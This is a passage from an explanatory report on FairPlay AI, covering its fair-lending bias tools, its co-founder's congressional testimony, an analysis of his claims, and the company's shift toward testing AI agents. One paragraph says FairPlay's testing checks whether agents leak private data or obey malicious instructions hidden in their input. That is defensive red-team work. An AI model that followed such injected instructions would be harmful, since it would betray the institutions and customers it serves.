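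Sources call Saleh either FairPlay's founder or its co-founder, and Fintech Meetup's page uses both titles. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *John Merrill, FairPlay AI Co-founder and CTO* identifies Merrill as co-founder and chief technology officer. Saleh also calls Merrill his co-founder, so "co-founder" is the more exact title for both men.

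## FairPlay's product, Saleh's testimony and the company's course, 2021 to 2026

### How the product works

By November 2021 FairPlay was selling two services to lenders, according to FairPlay (2021). Fairness Analysis tests a model the lender already uses, and Second Look re-scores applicants that model declined.

FairPlay's software first compares each protected group with a control group, using the model inputs, decisions and results that the lender supplies, as Artificial Lawyer's *FairPlay Targets Algorithmic Bias, Raises $4.5m For 'Fairness as a Service'* (2021) explains. FairPlay also used this approach to publish a ranking of 20 American cities by the fairness of their mortgage markets in 2020, with white men as the control group for Black, Hispanic and female buyers. Los Angeles ranked fairest for Black buyers and Cleveland least fair. The announcement doesn't mention any adjustment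 for income or credit history, so the ranking alone can't show that lenders discriminated.

The next step is to find which variables cause a gap. Saleh's favorite example is steady employment, which he told Kruze Consulting he sees "all the time" in credit models. It is obviously connected to repayment, but it counts against women who leave work temporarily to start a family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interrupted employment lowers female applicants' scores by 12 points on average and male applicants' by 4. That variable then accounts for 8 points of the difference between their average scores. FairPlay doesn't explain in its announcements how its software makes this calculation.

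### Two goals in one formula

The software then searches for a fairer model. Saleh's explanation is that an algorithm with a single goal pursues it at the expense of everything else. He contrasted Facebook, whose algorithm maximizes the time people spend on the site, with a self-driving Tesla, which has to reach its destination and also obey the rules of the road. A lending model could likewise have two goals, to predict default accurately and to keep the gap between groups small. FairPlay hasn't published a formula, but the usual way to write this idea is:

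L = E + λG

E is the prediction error, for example the share of past borrowers whose repayment the model predicts incorrectly. G is the gap between groups, here the difference in their approval rates. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts, and the computer looks for the model with the lowest total, L. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Error (E) | Gap (G) | L when λ = 0 | L when λ = 0.1 | L when λ = 0.5 |
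|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.18 | **0.100** | 0.118 | 0.190 |
| B | 0.102 | 0.10 | 0.102 | **0.112** | 0.152 |
| C | 0.115 | 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.119 | **0.135** |

With a weight of zero, only accuracy matters, so the computer picks model A. At 0.1 it picks B, which makes 20 more mistakes per 10,000 borrowers but cuts the gap from 18 percentage points to 10. At 0.5 it picks C, which makes another 130 mistakes to remove 6 more points. In this example, each point removed adds far more mistakes in the second step than in the first. Mathematics can't determine the right weight, so someone has to decide how many extra mistakes a smaller gap is worth.

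In Saleh's employment example, model A might deduct heavily for time out of work. That deduction falls mostly on women, so raising the weight penalizes it and the computer relies more on other evidence. Saleh mentions professional licenses, a stable address, no bankruptcies and bills paid on time. A woman with a career break and a strong record on these points might now get the loan, but one with a weak record would still be refused.

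With Second Look, the lender keeps its own model, and FairPlay's model checks whether declined applicants resemble good borrowers in ways the lender's model gave little weight to. Saleh justifies this second check by arguing that cut-offs are crude. If a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 680, it turns away some people at 679 whose finances are improving and accepts some at 690 whose finances are getting worse.

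### What Saleh told Congress

Saleh testified on May 7, 2021, less than a year after he and John Merrill began the work that became FairPlay. In his written statement, Saleh (2021), in *Remarks To The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, listed five questions that FairPlay's software lets a compliance officer answer:

1. Is there bias in the algorithm?
2. What causes it?
3. Was a fairer version possible?
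4. Would the fairer version cost the lender anything?
5. Were rejected customers shown how they could be approved later?

By November, FairPlay had replaced the last question, which concerned help for the borrower, with one about whether the lender gave declined applicants a Second Look, a service the lender could buy.

In his spoken testimony, Saleh concentrated on why lenders don't find fairer models and did not include the questions, according to the House Financial Services Committee transcript. He said most lenders remove credit scores from the algorithm, run it again and compare the results. The new model, he said, is nearly always fairer but less profitable, so the lender keeps the old one and writes a justification for it. Saleh wanted lenders to keep the credit score and use AI techniques to separate its predictive power from its effect on disparities.

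Stephen Hayes, on the same panel, said some banks had tested their models for years and did search for fairer versions, but he also called discrimination testing "very uneven, and oftentimes nonexistent". That supports Saleh's call for more testing, but not his account of how most lenders search for fairer models.

Saleh asked Congress and regulators to make more lenders test more often, and to extend testing beyond underwriting to marketing, pricing and debt collection. He also wanted guidance on how much profit a lender should give up for fairness, which is in effect guidance on choosing λ.

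His most debatable request was to ease the fear of liability for lenders who search thoroughly for disparities and fairer models. The problem he described is real, because a lender that tests its model and finds a large gap creates evidence that a plaintiff could use, which it could avoid by not testing. But protecting lenders that search could also protect one that finds a fairer model and ignores it. Saleh didn't specify what a lender would have to do with the results to qualify for protection.

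He kept pressing for guidance after the hearing. In December 2021, he and Merrill published a Brookings paper with three others, *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators* (Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). FairPlay later joined Zest AI, Upstart and others in a letter asking federal agencies for clear guidelines on AI fair-lending tools, according to the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC).

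### Credit enhancement

The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, asked the witnesses whether subsidies could help correct past unfairness. Saleh proposed credit enhancement, in which someone other than the lender takes on part of the risk. He cited "our experience working in emerging markets" without naming OPIC, whose guarantees worked on the same principle.

For example, suppose a lender expects 6 defaults on 100 loans to people with little credit history but fears there could be 12. A public fund could agree to cover any losses beyond the sixth default. The lender could then afford to make the loans, the borrowers would build credit histories, and the repayment records would help future models predict whether similar people would repay. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance added that a Canadian insurance subsidy had helped build better data in this way.

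This proposal addresses a problem that the two-goal formula can't solve. If a group barely appears in past loans, there is little evidence for predicting which of its members will repay, however much weight the formula gives to fairness. The drawback is that taxpayers or another backer must pay when borrowers default.

### Do fairness tools raise approvals by 10 to 30%?

Saleh told the task force that in many instances AI fairness tools had raised approval rates for protected groups by "anywhere from 10 to 30 percent without increasing risk". In his written statement, he gave the same range for "outcomes", which could include prices as well as approvals. He cited no data for either claim. FairPlay was so new that some of the results probably came from earlier work. He said the 2018 mortgage test showed that a lender could have approved about 10% more Black applicants, which matches the bottom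 of the range.

If the figures are relative increases, a lender that approves 420 of 1,000 Black applicants would approve between 462 and 546. If they are percentage points, it would approve between 520 and 720, which is much harder to believe without extra risk. "Risk" is also ambiguous, because a lender that approves more people at the same default rate can still have more defaults in total.

Dave Girouard, the chief executive of the online lending platform Upstart, gave a more specific figure at the same hearing. He said Upstart's model had helped banks approve 34% more Black borrowers over three years than a traditional model would have. This figure also comes from the company itself, but Upstart was sending test results to the CFPB every quarter. The gain is of a different kind, however, because Upstart was replacing a traditional model with a more accurate one.

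Melissa Koide, who runs the research group FinRegLab, was more cautious. She told the task force that public research on machine-learning underwriting was limited. It generally supported the claim that such models predict better, but their effects on fairness and inclusion seemed to depend on the data. Some sources suggested that machine learning widened access when it used ordinary credit-bureau records, while other studies found mixed or negative effects when lenders added further data. Koide was discussing machine learning in general, so her caution doesn't refute Saleh's claim about tools designed to reduce bias, but it makes the missing evidence more important.

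Alcarva's 2026 study of a European lender offers some support for Saleh's "without increasing risk" claim. One of its repaired models was both fairer and more accurate than the simple statistical model, but less accurate than the unrepaired neural network. The claim is therefore most plausible for a lender replacing an old scorecard, which could gain both fairness and accuracy. A lender already using the best available model would have to give up some accuracy. The study measured how well the models rank borrowers, not how many more loans an American lender could safely make.

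### How many declined applicants would have repaid?

In February 2022 Saleh told Kruze Consulting that among the Black, brown and female applicants whom lenders decline, 25% to 33% of the highest-scoring ones perform as well as the riskiest white men who get approved. He cited no data for this figure either.

The claim covers only the "highest-scoring" Black applicants a lender declines, so it implies fewer additional approvals than it may seem to. If a lender declines 580 of 1,000 Black applicants and the highest-scoring group is the top 100 of those declined, the lender could approve another 25 to 33 people, or 6% to 8% more than its original 420. If the claim covered all 580, the lender could approve another 145 to 191, or 35% to 46% more. The podcast's host seemed to take it in the broader sense, but Saleh then said he meant people just below the lender's threshold.

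A lender can't directly check its decision to decline an applicant, because that person has no loan from it to repay. The best test is to approve a random sample of people it would normally decline and see whether they repay, though this can be expensive. Credit-bureau records can show how declined applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found another loan may have been better risks than those who didn't. A lender can also test the second model on its own past borrowers, by treating the weakest as declined and checking whether the model picks out those who repaid. The cheapest method is to assume that declined applicants would have repaid like similar approved borrowers. Second Look already relies on that similarity, so testing it this way would be circular.

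Saleh didn't explain which method he used. At one point he said declined applicants "perform" as well, and at another that they "would have performed" as well, which suggests an estimate.

Even with good repayment data, the figure lacks a comparison with declined white men. People just below any cut-off should be nearly as reliable as people just above it. If 25% to 33% of declined white men would also have done as well as the riskiest approved borrowers, the figure would show that the cut-off is imprecise, not that it is biased.

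### The objection to using group membership

The formula is open to the mortgage bankers' objection to race-conscious choices, because the computer needs each past applicant's group to calculate the gap. Hayes told the task force that the best testing programs keep such traits, and close substitutes for them, out of a model's variables. A model can use the traits in training and still meet that standard, since it can score new applicants without data on their sex or race.

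Saleh replies that "fairness through blindness" has failed. He told Kruze Consulting that Black home ownership was as low as when Congress passed the Fair Housing Act, and that newer techniques work because they take group membership into account. The home-ownership comparison is weak evidence, because wealth, income and house prices also affect who owns a home. His employment example is more persuasive, since a model without data on which applicants are women can't detect that it is penalizing them for career breaks.

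He also said regulators had become more willing to allow such information when lenders use it to help excluded groups, though he didn't name any regulators. The CFPB, at least, is no longer so willing. Lawyers discussing the bureau's 2026 rule in Troutman's *CFPB's Reg B Final Rule* thought lenders could still test for disparities. But one of them, Chris Willis, said the bureau had warned that explicitly balancing a model by race to equalize adverse impact ratios would be disparate treatment.

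Second Look carries a further risk if it excludes some declined applicants. Saleh told Kruze Consulting that FairPlay re-scores all of a lender's declined applicants. But *FairPlay Raises $10 Million to Help Fintechs and FIs Reduce Bias*, the company's 2022 funding announcement in FF News, describes the service as re-scoring declined applications "for borrowers from protected groups". If so, a declined white man with an identical file would get no second chance, which looks much more like disparate treatment than re-scoring everyone does. The announcement's wording may just be loose marketing.

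### Funding and customers

FairPlay's own announcements confirm both of its early funding rounds. It raised $4.5 million in seed funding in November 2021, in a round led by Third Prime Capital, and later raised $10 million in a Series A round led by the investment firm Nyca Partners. *FairPlay raises $10m in Series A funding to reduce bias in lending* (Cardoza, 2022) dates the Series A to July 2022.

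In February 2025 the company announced that it had raised another $10 million from Infinity Ventures, JPMorganChase and Nyca, bringing the total from its three rounds to $24.5 million. FairPlay (2025) also reported that its business had tripled in 2024, but gave no revenue figure.

FairPlay first named a customer, the lender Figure Technologies, in the 2021 announcement. Two more lenders, Happy Money and Octane, were customers by the 2022 funding round. Pathward, a national bank based in South Dakota, signed a three-year contract in early 2025, according to ImpactAlpha. FairPlay said that year that its customers included several of the top banks, but did not name them. None of these sources reports how many more people any named customer approved using FairPlay, or how well those borrowers repaid.

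### From "fairness-as-a-service" to "AI enablement"

FairPlay called itself the first "fairness-as-a-service" company from its early days and still did so in the February 2025 announcement. By July 28, 2025, it was "an AI enablement company for financial services", according to *Into the CFPB Void* (Johnson, 2025), a podcast page that FairPlay sponsored. The new description covers building, testing and monitoring many kinds of AI models, with bias testing as one item among several.

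No source found gives President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact as the reason, though it came between those two dates. FairPlay was already broadening its business before the order. In 2022 it planned to expand into insurance, marketing and fraud, and its February 2025 announcement called its products "AI safety solutions."

FairPlay said its customers included insurance carriers by 2025, though its announcement didn't name any. Insurers use models to set prices and decide whom to cover, so the same comparison between groups can apply to premiums as well as approvals.

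The larger change was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. In September 2025 FairPlay (2025) announced that it would test agents made by Arva AI, whose software screens businesses and transactions for financial crime. According to its product page, FairPlay's *We Don't Test If the Agent Runs*, the company first maps which tools an agent can use and when it must ask a person for approval. It then tests whether the agent leaks private data, gets stuck in loops or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. Finally, it gives the agent realistic cases and grades its decisions against standards written by specialists. In a hypothetical case, a company owner's name closely resembles one on a sanctions list, and the agent should ask for more evidence before blocking the account. The developer fixes any failures and FairPlay runs the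 same cases again.

None of the tests listed on that page measures differences between protected groups, so this work departs from FairPlay's original purpose. The page also advertises the service to companies that sell agents, as a way to close deals with banks faster. If the seller pays for the test, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Saleh had made a similar complaint about the consultants and law firms that lenders paid to defend their models.

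### Saleh's views in 2025 and 2026

Saleh's public comments on AI agents are mostly about making them safe to use. In the Arva announcement, he said financial institutions need assurance that their AI systems are "safe, reliable, and regulator-ready". In an undated interview with JPMorganChase, he predicted that agents might soon act for both institutions and customers, and said most institutions lacked the tools to establish quickly that their models were compliant. He still described finding good borrowers whom lenders miss as a goal, but the measures of success he listed didn't include the gap between protected groups. They were higher approval rates, more customers accepting offers, gains spread across the customer base and faster approval of new models.

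His views on the federal retreat from disparate impact are less clear. In July 2025 he joined Alex Johnson's podcast for an episode on the weakened CFPB. According to the published summary, following 50 sets of state rules could cost lenders more than following one federal standard, and a pause in federal enforcement doesn't protect them from later claims. The summary doesn't attribute these points to Saleh or anyone else. Both guests had ties to his company. Abby Hogan worked there, according to FairPlay's *Into the CFPB Void*, and David Silberman was on its advisory board.

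FairPlay took the same position in *Rohit 2.0*, an unsigned post apparently from December 2025. The title refers to Rohit Chopra, the former CFPB director, who had begun advising Democratic state attorneys general. FairPlay acknowledged the federal retreat but argued that states were taking over. It advised lenders to follow the strictest state's standard and keep searching for less discriminatory alternatives. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule shows that state enforcement is a real risk for lenders, but FairPlay also had a product to sell them, and it ended the post by offering a demonstration of its state-by-state monitoring.

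No public statement by Saleh on the CFPB's April 2026 final rule has turned up. The statistical consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI joined the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit against the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). FairPlay, which had worked with the alliance on mortgage fairness, is not among the plaintiffs.
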